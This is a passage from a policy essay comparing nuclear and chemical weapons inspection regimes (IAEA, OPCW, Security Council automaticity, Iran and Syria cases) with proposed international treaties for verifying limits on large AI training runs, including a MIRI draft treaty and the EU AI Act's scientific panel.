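By 2018 he had softened the last stage. The extra access would still be automatic, but after 60 days the Council would only have to meet at once and vote on sanctions. It could choose how severe they were, and the permanent members would keep their vetoes. He also suggested that, if a state left the treaty, the permanent members should declare that none of them intended to veto sanctions alone. The declaration would not bind them, but a member that cast a lone veto would be breaking a public promise.

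The Council had adopted none of this by 2018. It came closest in September 2009, when it stressed in resolution 1887 that cases of non-compliance should come before the Council, but the resolution created no binding procedure.

Christopher Ford, a former US official who had attended the IAEA Board's meetings on Iran, predicted the failure. In *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*, Ford (2009) explained that the five permanent members normally all have to accept a measure before the Council can act. Under an automatic rule, they would all have to agree before they could stop a measure, so the real decision would move from the Council to the IAEA's Board. He saw no reason for Russia and China to give up their ability to protect a state such as Iran, and he suspected that merely asking them to would invite a veto.

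Ford sympathized with the aim and thought Goldschmidt's extra inspection rights had some chance because they stayed close to the agency's existing job. He had much less hope for a plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official, which would have moved from a demand in the first week to a trade cut-off in the third, a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth.

Six years later, Russia and China did accept a reversed veto, in the Iran deal. They probably did so because the snapback covered only Iran, expired after ten years and came with sanctions relief that Iran wanted. Goldschmidt's resolution would have applied indefinitely to any of their partners and offered nothing in return.

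Goldschmidt (2011), in *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea*, argued that states would find it easier to agree on responses in advance, behind a "veil of ignorance" about which states they would be used against. The argument is weaker for the permanent members of the Security Council, who know roughly which governments they tend to protect. It would be weaker still for AI. The nuclear proposal applied only to states without nuclear weapons, so none of the five risked a penalty. The United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, would both know that an automatic response could be used against them.

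### When the council does nothing

Findings sometimes have consequences even when governments can't agree on a collective response. The best documented examples are national sanctions over Syria. In January 2017 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 18 senior Syrian officials, citing the conclusions of the UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism about chlorine attacks. On 28 February Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have imposed international sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria. The European Union still added four senior officers to its own sanctions list in March and 16 more officials and scientists in July.

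These measures did not stop the attacks. The Syrian air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah within days of the first European listings. Syria's leaders were already under heavy Western sanctions, and Russia, the government with the most influence over them, rejected the findings. National sanctions come from governments that believe the experts, and those governments were often already hostile to the accused.

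They do not always depend on a finding, either. On the day of the veto over Iran, the United States imposed sanctions on two companies accused of helping Iran use digital currencies, as part of a campaign it was already running.

Criminal courts have been slower. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad in November 2023, ten years after the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because Assad was still president when it was issued. He had since lost office, so investigating judges issued a new one. A UN mission had confirmed in 2013 that sarin was used at Ghouta, but its mandate did not allow it to say who used it. To connect the attack to Assad, the French case relied on survivors and on evidence collected by campaign groups. An official finding can spare prosecutors from proving again that a crime took place, but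 they still have to prove who was guilty.

The clearest example of a correction comes from Egypt. When the IAEA's secretariat reported Egypt's undeclared nuclear work in 2005, the Board passed no resolution and did not ask for the report to be made public. Egypt's atomic energy authority had told the agency that it lacked the power to control all the nuclear material in the country. In 2006 a presidential decree and several ministerial ones redefined the authority's powers, and it then searched the whole country. According to an agency report that Goldschmidt quotes, the authority found more unreported material, including items made of depleted uranium, and Egypt declared it.

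Egypt wanted to remain in good standing, and its officials may have lacked the authority they needed. The correction was also incomplete, because inspectors still could not explain some enriched uranium particles they had found at a research centre. More generally, Goldschmidt judges that naming uncooperative states in the agency's annual report has often had a positive effect. Only governments see the full report, so a finding may not need a large audience to embarrass a state.

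North Korea shows how little effect a finding can have on a determined government. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993 and declared it non-compliant every year for a decade, with no additional penalties. China supplied it with fuel oil and threatened to veto any resolution against it. The Council first imposed binding sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country tested a nuclear weapon.

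Iran may be a similar case. Diplomats said on 9 September 2026 that the Board had voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). The Board had found Iran in non-compliance fifteen months earlier. Eight days after the diplomats' statement, the Council could not agree even to keep a panel of experts.

The effect of a finding about the data centre would depend on what the host state had to lose. A country that needed foreign chips, cloud services or investors would have good reason to correct a breach once its suppliers had read the report. The United States designs most of the chips and owns most of the computing power, so a published finding against it would have to work mainly through American courts, press and voters.

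### What a tight link does to the experts

If a response follows automatically from a finding, anyone who wants to prevent the response has to prevent the finding, as the 2003 quarrel over the word "non-compliance" showed. Findlay describes the same effect on governors, who are reluctant to report a fellow member and tend to ask for more verification instead, partly because they would rather keep a case themselves than give it to an unpredictable Security Council.

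Ford feared that automatic sanctions would make this much worse. The Board had argued for more than three years over whether to report Iran to the Security Council, even though its vote would not itself impose penalties. His account is partisan and scathing about ElBaradei and the Europeans, but the history of the WTO's judges supports his general point. Once losing countries could no longer stop rulings from taking effect, the judges who wrote them became more important, and the United States eventually blocked their appointments.

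Inspectors can also come under pressure without anyone contacting them. If they know that their report will trigger an embargo, they have reason to demand more certainty before they write it. If their estimates have a standard error of a factor of 1.5, raising the standard from "more likely than not" to 95 per cent certainty would cut their chance of reporting a run at twice the limit from about 96 per cent to about 53 per cent. The threat of an embargo would then leave almost half of such runs without any response.

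An honest decision to wait for more evidence would cause no scandal, and outsiders could not easily tell it from timidity. Goldschmidt's argument that officials would not risk covering up a breach therefore does not apply to such a decision.

The Iran deal avoided some of this by letting governments trigger the return of sanctions. France, Germany and Britain had to complain in their own names, so they took most of the blame, though Iran accused the IAEA of bias as well. The drawback is that a response needs a government willing to accuse another, and few would volunteer to accuse the United States or China.

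Another way to lower the stakes is to make only the early steps automatic. Extra inspections are inexpensive and reversible, and they produce better evidence. If inspectors reported a 74 per cent chance that the data centre had broken the limit, more inspectors could arrive the next week without a vote. An embargo on the host country could still require 28 of 41 votes. This approach is close to the part of Goldschmidt's plan that Ford thought governments might accept, although the Council has not accepted even that.

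Drafters would also have to decide what ends a response. Ford objected to plans that lift the penalty once a state corrects the violation inspectors happened to find. In his view, Iran risked very little by building secret sites, because it kept the ones nobody noticed and merely had to declare the others. The problem would be worse for AI, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. The host state could let inspectors seal the chips, show them that it had deleted the model, and keep a copy elsewhere. A penalty meant to deter the next run would therefore have to outlast the correction, for example by barring that operator from registering any large run for the following two years.

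## The objection that findings are themselves political

Dividing the work between experts and governments makes sense only if the experts' findings are not themselves political. Accused governments often say they are. Russia called the UN's North Korea panel a weapon of the West. Iran's state-run Press TV wrote of the "weaponization of nuclear oversight" in *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), after the IAEA's Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council.

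Governments accused of violations have a motive to call findings political, but some lawyers and former officials without that motive share parts of the objection. It combines four claims: governments choose whom to investigate and by what rules, they control the experts' jobs, their intelligence agencies supply the evidence, and a finding can help to start a war whatever the experts intended.

### Who gets inspected

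Careful inspection can't make up for unfair rules about who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from the safeguards that its other members must accept. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so inspectors see only the sites those governments have agreed to open. Inspectors have no right to look for nuclear weapons in Israel, which most experts believe has them. In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a treaty member that had agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear material.

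Governments also choose which cases to pursue. The United States, which had bombed the sites in question, joined Britain, France and Germany in submitting the September 2026 resolution that referred Iran to the Security Council. It passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

A biased choice of suspects does not make any particular finding false, which is the usual reply to this objection, but a set of true findings can still give a false picture. Suppose two countries each have 100 data centres, four of which are breaking the rules. If inspectors visit 50 sites in one country and five in the other, they can expect to find two breaches in the first and will probably find none in the second. The public would conclude that only the first country cheats.

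A rule for choosing sites would solve this problem. Inspectors could draw sites by lot from the register, visit every site above a certain size, or publish the number of visits next to the number of breaches. Such a rule would not help if the agreement exempted some states or set a limit designed to suit the leading countries. If an AI agreement exempted American and Chinese laboratories, the objection would still succeed even if the inspectors were scrupulous. A limit set just above the largest run the leading countries have completed would bind only the countries trying to catch up.

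### Did the IAEA judge Iran by the wrong rules?

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, has argued that the IAEA went beyond its powers in Iran. In August 2012 the director-general reported that the agency could verify that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material. He added that the agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material, and so could not conclude that all its material was in peaceful use. In *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards*, a post on Arms Control Law, Joyner accepts only the first statement as part of the agency's job.

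Joyner reasoned that an international organisation has only the powers that states give it. Iran's safeguards agreement lets the agency check nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody has diverted it to weapons. He argued that the power to search for undeclared material comes from the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, which Iran had signed but not ratified. States would have had no reason to write the protocol, on his reading, if the original agreement already covered undeclared material. In 2006 the Security Council called on Iran to ratify the protocol, but Joyner read "calls on" as an invitation, and he did not think the Council could enlarge another organisation's mandate.

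The agency repeatedly claimed in a footnote to its reports that the Board had confirmed the wider reading many times since 1992, citing a Board meeting of March 1995. Joyner also checked the minutes of that meeting and found only a summary read out by the chairman, on which the Board never voted. The Philippines complained that the chairman had consulted only some members. Brazil welcomed an assurance that accepting the proposals would not mean endorsing the secretariat's legal interpretations.

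Ford's *IAEA Legal Standards* (2012) reproduces a debate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which critics answered Joyner. Ford pointed out that the agreement applies safeguards to "all" nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities, not only to what Iran declares. He argued that on Joyner's reading, a state could escape inspection by leaving a plant out of its declaration, and Iran would never have been in non-compliance, even while it was hiding its enrichment work. Joyner had accepted that Iran was once in non-compliance but maintained that it had since corrected this. It is hard to see how he could accept the earlier finding if undeclared work was outside the agency's authority.

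Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist, added that the agency had rarely looked for undeclared material before the Iraqi case, and that the reasons were practical, not legal. He noted that the agency's member states had recently described safeguards as a check on whether declarations are both correct and complete, and he could find no record of an objection. He also pointed out that the agency had been similarly unable to give full assurance about more than 50 states besides Iran.

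The critics have the stronger argument about the agency's mandate. In 1993, four years before the Additional Protocol, the Board demanded access to undeclared sites in North Korea. The protocol gave inspectors better tools for work that was already part of their job. But Joyner was right about the footnote, because a chairman's summary is weak evidence that a Board has "confirmed" a disputed reading of the law.

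The dispute still matters, because the June 2025 finding against Iran concerned undeclared material and would have little basis if Joyner were right. An AI agreement could prevent a similar dispute with one sentence allowing inspectors to look for unregistered data centres and training runs. Otherwise, the operator of a hidden run could argue that the monitoring body was entitled to check only the register.

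### Who hires and fires the inspectors

In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani believed Washington wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have let his inspectors into the country while Washington made its case against it. The OPCW's members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The next year an international labour tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

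Governments can also choose an agency head they expect to agree with them. Shortly before Yukiya Amano took over the IAEA in 2009, American diplomats reported that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, including on Iran. The cable leaked in 2010, a year before he published the agency's most detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons work. It records only the diplomats' impression, and Amano had reason to flatter them because he was about to start a difficult job, but Iran could hardly ignore it.

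Inspected states also have some control over who the experts are. They can refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones.

The current director-general, Rafael Grossi, has been running for UN Secretary-General while reporting on Iran. Argentina nominated him in November 2025. The General Assembly had asked candidates with jobs in the UN system to "consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports that Grossi said he had seriously considered it, but that his responsibilities meant he had to continue. His rival Rebeca Grynspan temporarily stepped down as head of the UN's trade and development agency, according to PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026).

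A candidate for UN secretary-general needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, so any of the five permanent members could block Grossi. A former senior UN official gave PassBlue the example of Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian control. If something went wrong there and Grossi wanted to take a hard line against Russia, Russia could tell him to back off, and he would know that it could veto him for his next job. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, expected Grossi to avoid angering the United States, and thought he would find this easy on Iran.

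Iran, which has no seat on the Council, openly opposed Grossi's candidacy. Its UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused him of failing to condemn the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites and said this cast doubt on whether he could act "without political bias or fear of powerful states", according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (2025). In November 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna was still accusing him of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026).

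Sam Daws, who worked in Kofi Annan's office at the UN, defended Grossi to PassBlue as a neutral and steady international civil servant. Daws also thought it was unclear whether the General Assembly's request covered the IAEA, which is only loosely attached to the UN. Jean Krasno, who campaigns for a woman to become Secretary-General, questioned why Grossi had called Iran non-compliant just before the attacks of June 2025. But the Board had asked for his assessment the previous November, a year before his nomination.

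Grossi's candidacy has not succeeded so far. He came second in an informal poll of the Council on 30 October, with nine votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that a month later he had seven votes in favour and eight against, three of the eight from permanent members. The Council had still not chosen anyone by 4 December. The main contenders were Grynspan and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, who had cut the number of permanent members opposing her from three to one, according to Farge and Brunnstrom's *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground* (2026).

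The ballots are secret, so nobody outside the Council can tell whether Grossi's reports on Iran lost him votes. The United States wanted a finding against Iran, while Russia and China voted against it, so no report could have pleased all five permanent members. He would have the same conflict of interest if he lost, because readers would still wonder what he might have written if he had not been a candidate.

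Drafters can reduce this problem with rules on tenure and dismissal. The head of an AI monitoring body could serve a single seven-year term and be barred from seeking another international post until two years after leaving. An independent tribunal could rule on any dismissal before it took effect, which would have helped Bustani. These rules would not stop governments from appointing a friend. Requiring support from two thirds of the members, including states on both sides of the main rivalry, would make that harder, but it could also leave the post empty.

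### Do experts favour the governments behind them?

Statistical studies of other international bodies give the suspicion some support. The closest parallel is Judith Kelley's 2009 article *D-Minus Elections*, which used data on 591 international election-monitoring missions. Even after accounting for the number of irregularities, Kelley found that monitors' verdicts partly followed the interests of their member states and donors. Monitors also seemed to judge some elections leniently to reward progress or avoid setting off violence. ElBaradei may have had similar reasons for avoiding the word "non-compliance".

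Numerical estimates can be biased too. In 2008 Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland examined the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. They found that countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts, which made their economies look healthier. The researchers could detect this because the actual inflation figures came out later. A secret training run has no later official figure to check against, so a similar bias in a monitoring body's estimates could go unnoticed for years.

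Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence in 2005 that judges at the International Court of Justice favour the states that appointed them, and also states about as rich as their own. Erik Voeten found no evidence in 2008 that judges at the European Court of Human Rights voted along cultural or geopolitical lines, but he found some evidence that those with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. This last finding is a good argument for long, single terms.

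An inspector counting serial numbers in a warehouse has much less room for leniency than a monitor summing up a whole election. The bias in these studies is therefore most relevant to the judgements inspectors make, such as how large a margin of error to report. An inspection body could check for it by giving the same anonymised power records to teams of different nationalities and comparing their estimates. If American and Chinese inspectors gave systematically different figures, the body would learn of the bias before it accused anyone.

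### Evidence from spies

The sceptics' strongest example is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent the commission most of its inspectors, the United States flew U-2 spy planes on its behalf, and several intelligence agencies passed it information. From the mid-1990s, some inspectors carried radio scanners to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, and they relied on foreign agencies to help interpret the recordings.

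Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security organisations around Saddam Hussein that the inspectors had been investigating. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, without the commission's knowledge. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until almost four years after the bombing.

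This did more damage than a biased report would have, because a state can answer a report but can't undo a visit that helped an enemy choose its targets. Any government that let inspectors map the power supply and cooling of its largest data centre would have the same worry.

In response to the scandal, the Security Council made the new inspectors UN employees when it replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Hans Blix, who led them, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that nothing go back in return. Inspectors could also reject the intelligence they received. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, whose president had publicly accused Iraq of seeking African uranium, invaded less than two weeks later. American search teams then found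 no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the inspectors had been closer to the truth than the agencies that supplied them with intelligence.

The evidence about Iran's past weapons work is harder to judge. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and fitting a new payload into a missile. Iran called them forgeries and complained that the agency would not hand over copies of much of the material, because the states that had supplied the material did not allow it. Gareth Porter, an American journalist, argued that the drawings in the documents showed a missile nose that Iran had already abandoned.

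In November 2011 the IAEA judged its information about possible military dimensions to Iran's nuclear programme to be "overall, credible". It had more than a thousand pages of documents, information from more than ten member states, and the results of its own inquiries, and considered them consistent with one another. But allied intelligence agencies share information, so ten states that had read the same files would not be ten independent sources. Secret evidence is also difficult to rebut, because Iran could deny the contents of documents it had not seen but could not test them.

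Later evidence supported the agency's main conclusion. In December 2015 the agency reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, that some activities had continued afterwards, and that it had no credible indications of any after 2009. In 2018 Israel stole a large archive on the programme from a warehouse in Tehran, and publicly said that another site, Turquzabad, had been used to store nuclear equipment and material. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

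Israel had a strong interest in the outcome, but the laboratories that analysed the samples did not need to trust it. Iran later suggested that someone might have planted the uranium particles they found. Even so, anyone who doubts the IAEA's judgement can at least argue about physical evidence rather than an anonymous informer's claims.

An AI monitoring body could use tips only to choose sites, pass no information back to the suppliers, and give the accused state all the evidence behind a finding. It would still depend on which tips it received. American agencies would report on Chinese data centres and Chinese agencies on American ones, so it would matter less that neither side reported on itself. But they might never report a data centre in a country that neither wanted to embarrass. To find such sites, the body would need its own satellite images and electricity records.

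### The day after the finding

Israel attacked Iran one day after the Board's June 2025 finding. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war. Iran accused Grossi of "partiality and passivity" over the attacks. In September 2026 its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, complained that certain countries were using IAEA reports to build legal cases against other states, according to Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026).

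According to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*, Grossi rejected the idea that the agency's reports had contributed to the conflict, saying, "Our reports reflect technical facts, not political judgments." Alvira makes a similar defence, arguing that the secretariat's work is technical, that the Board's process can be political, and that Iran's accusations confuse the two.

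This answers a charge of bad faith but does not address the consequences of a finding. UN inspectors had already faced a similar case in Iraq. Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, reported on 15 December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating, and the bombing began the next day. After two such cases, no head of a monitoring body can claim to be surprised if a government uses a report as a reason to attack.

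The finding probably did not cause the Israeli attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the Board voted. The vote gave Israel a better justification for something it already intended to do. Staying silent would also have had political effects. If Grossi had withheld his assessment, the public would have had to rely on intelligence agencies for information about Iran's programme. It also would not have heard him say that he had no credible indications of a current weapons programme, which was one of the best arguments against the attack.

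The events that followed are a bigger problem for defenders of separation. Inspectors could not examine the bombed sites, and a standoff over access to them preceded the referral of September 2026, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Baghaei blamed the American and Israeli attacks for what the Board called non-compliance, Xinhua reports. The United States had therefore helped create the conditions for a finding that it then sponsored.

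Baghaei's account omits that the June 2025 finding came before the attacks and concerned material that Iran had failed to explain for years, and that Iran itself decided to shut out the inspectors. But a bare statement that inspectors "could not verify" hides the bombing's role. An AI monitoring body that reports it could not verify something could be required to state in the same paragraph why its inspectors had no access, and to distinguish a data centre that a state had closed from one that a rival had destroyed.

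The experts' work should still be kept separate from the governments' decisions. A report written jointly by diplomats and inspectors could be used to justify an attack just as easily, and critics would have less reason to believe its facts. The danger of such misuse is a better reason to slow down the response than to change who writes the finding.

### Can anyone draw the line?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, raised a more basic doubt in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise American regulators on matters such as pesticides, air pollution and drugs. Officials, companies and scientists kept arguing over which questions counted as scientific. Whoever succeeded in calling a question "science" kept opponents outside science from settling it by politics. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn had named this kind of dispute "boundary work".

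Jasanoff found that the more successful advisory committees negotiated the boundary between science and policy with officials as they went along, rather than keeping the two strictly apart. Their advice drew some of its authority from this negotiation. She thought committees should aim for "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge sound enough to support a decision without making the people at risk wait for a certainty that science can't provide.

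Several disputes in international monitoring fit her account. At the IAEA, ElBaradei's lawyers decided whether it was up to the inspectors or the Board to find "non-compliance". At the OPCW, the director-general set aside an engineer's doubts about Douma partly on the ground that they concerned attribution, not fact-finding. In both cases, officials settled a substantive dispute by deciding whether it fell within the inspectors' technical role.

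People can negotiate the line between technical findings and political decisions and still apply it reliably. Governments negotiated the border between France and Spain, yet a customs officer can tell which side a lorry is on. Jasanoff's evidence rules out the idea that nature determines where expertise stops, but it does not show that inspectors who count 400 unregistered chips are making a political decision. The practical danger she identified is that someone will move the line during a case to get the result they want.

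The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, faced the same problem in a 1983 report known as the Red Book. Regulators had been fighting with industry over chemicals that might cause cancer, and some people wanted to move the scientific work from the regulators to a separate central body. The council's committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous something is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. It wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct, but advised against splitting them between institutions, since assessors might then lose touch with the decisions their work was meant to inform.

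The committee acknowledged that assessment involves policy choices. When evidence was lacking, assessors had to choose between plausible assumptions, such as how to infer the effect of a low dose in humans from a high dose in rats. The committee therefore recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices and apply them uniformly, so that nobody could pick an assumption to suit a particular chemical. The rule that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations would serve the same purpose in an AI agreement.

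In 1996 another committee of the council revised part of this view in *Understanding Risk*. It argued that a technically good assessment could still fail if it answered the wrong question. It therefore recommended that analysis and discussion alternate from the start, instead of scientists working alone and explaining their results at the end. It also recommended that the people affected help define the problem.

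The 1996 advice suits the stage before anyone is a suspect. Governments, companies and independent scientists could argue in public about what counts as a single training run, which sites to inspect and how much certainty to require, and could reopen those rules every two years. Following the same advice after an accusation would be a mistake, because the accused state would be one of the affected parties and could use every discussion to delay the finding. Individual cases call for the 1983 advice, with inspectors applying the rules as they stood on the day the run began.

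This arrangement works only where negotiators can write the rules in advance. It would not yet cover dangerous capabilities, because experts have not agreed on how to test for them. Inspectors and governments would have to decide what a finding about these capabilities meant when they already knew which state it concerned, and the critics would then be right that the finding was political.

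## Where current AI proposals draw the line

The most detailed draft of an AI compliance regime comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants the world to stop developing superintelligent AI until somebody knows how to do it safely. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published fifteen articles of a draft treaty built around a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign it and that many of the numbers are guesses. But they name a decision-maker for almost every step between a suspected breach and a response, which few other proposals do.

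### Two governments and a technical body

An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, though others could join later. It would decide by consensus, so either government could block any new measure. Experts would work in a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general, and either government could veto their decisions too. Other countries could sign the treaty but would have no vote, and the Council could amend it without their consent. A country that objected could leave only after 12 months' notice and would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips.

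Scher and colleagues modelled the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors and the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but did not keep the voting rules of either. No state has a veto at the IAEA or the OPCW, whereas under their MIRI draft either government could block an inspection on its own.

The draft has more in common with the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Scher and colleagues also cite. Each side checked the other with satellites and inspectors and drew its own conclusions. The United States needed no ruling from anyone when it left one of these treaties in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. There are good reasons to copy this arrangement for AI. A treaty without the United States and China would achieve little, neither is likely to let smaller countries judge it, and two governments can change a rule faster than forty.

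### What the experts could do before a vote

Although the two governments would hold vetoes, the technical body could do more on its own initiative than the staff of the IAEA or the OPCW can. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor every declared data centre continuously. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100 chips can do that much computation in about a week, so a French company training a modest model would need both inspectors' approval.

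If monitoring of an approved run revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body could order a pause until it judged the run safe. Operators would also have to switch off any chips whose use the body could not verify. Experts at the nuclear and chemical organisations report their findings and leave the response to governments. Under this proposal, the experts would respond first, and a government that disagreed would have to veto their decision.

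The director-general could also change the limits. If researchers discovered a training method that needed only a third of the computation, for example, the director-general could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP the same day, provided that delay posed a security risk. The old limit would return after thirty days unless both governments approved the new one, so a government whose companies wanted to use the method could restore the old limit by withholding approval. If the new limit instead stayed until both governments agreed to cancel it, that government would have to persuade its rival. It is also unclear whether either government could use its general veto before the thirty days ended.

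### A verdict that either power could block

A state that suspected a breach would first raise its concern with the other state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Council could order an inspection, determine that a violation had occurred, and then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions.

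Scher and colleagues do not say what happens when the accused sits on the Council. But since the Council acts by consensus and no article excludes an accused member from the vote, either the United States or China could block a verdict against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the accuser and the accused from the vote on a challenge inspection. In a council of two, that rule would leave nobody to vote, and excluding only the accused would make the accuser the sole judge.

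However, neither power could keep the evidence from the other. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered, including monitoring data and inspection results. If an American data centre on the register ran a suspicious job, Chinese analysts would see the same power readings as the inspectors, even if Washington disputed the finding.

This protection is much weaker for a secret site. Nobody monitors it, so the evidence would have to come from a challenge inspection, which the host power could veto. For other evidence, Scher and colleagues rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. They also want challenge inspectors to pass on only relevant information, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on filtering.

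A blocked verdict might not matter to the two powers, since each would have the data and its own analysts. It would matter more to the other parties, which would have neither and would still face the consequences. Under Article XII, any state with "credible evidence" that another was trying to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls protective actions, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Except in emergencies, these actions are meant as a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

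The acting state would judge whether its own evidence was credible. Under a definition elsewhere in the draft, any unauthorised run above the limit is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, which would make that judgement easier. An estimated 74 per cent chance that a run was over the limit might therefore be enough to justify an attack without a verdict from the Council. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if the United States or China were the attacker, that state could also block any criticism.

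Scher and colleagues set their deadlines in hours and days so that states would wait for a ruling before acting. A state that expected its rival to block the ruling would have no reason to wait. The veto would make the treaty acceptable to both powers but leave each with fewer peaceful ways to deal with a breach by the other.

Publication would depend mostly on the director-general, who could release detailed information to the parties or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This authority appears in an article about testing declared models, so a government could argue that it does not cover a hidden run. Either power could try to veto a release it learned of in time. Either could also refuse the director-general a second four-year term, though dismissing them would require both powers. No article requires the technical body to publish a finding,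 but a state that attacked a data centre would have to publicly state its reasons and targets.

### Leaving the penalty, or the judgement, to somebody else

The framework by Baker and colleagues covers only how to detect a breach, not how to penalize it. They note that nuclear safeguards also separate detection from penalties. They leave open whether the inspectors should work for a government or an international body, so any rule on publication could be added to their scheme.

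Engineers may one day build chips that block prohibited work, which could undo the separation between technical findings and political decisions. Such a chip would detect a breach and prevent it at the same moment, so nobody could first consider whether the alarm was false. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

Baker and colleagues' framework would also miss some runs that the MIRI draft bans. They aim to detect computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40 per cent of top speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ could be illegal under MIRI's limit but too small for their methods to detect reliably.

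The conditional AI safety treaty would give experts the most authority. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends it after reviewing other proposals. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose a computing threshold and examine every model above it during development. If they decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. The experts would therefore decide whether a risk was acceptable as well as establish the facts, and governments would only carry out the decision.

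The problem is that the institutes belong to governments. Scholefield and colleagues expect some tests to need so much access and such high security clearance that an institute may be able to run them only on its own country's models. Other countries would then have to accept its results. American and Chinese institutes would each judge their own country's models, so in the cases that matter most the accused state's own officials would make the finding. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no single official institute, and five organisations did similar work between them.

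They do not propose rules for handling disagreements between institutes or for publishing results. They do suggest that an international body might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. That body would be a natural choice to make the findings on chips and computation, which people from any country can check, while the institutes start the harder work of agreeing how to test for dangerous capabilities. Britain's institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

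### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU already separates the roles of experts and officials, though in a system that regulates companies, not states. Its AI Act created a scientific panel, to which the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 independent experts for two years on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The experts may not work for AI developers. They can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in that category.

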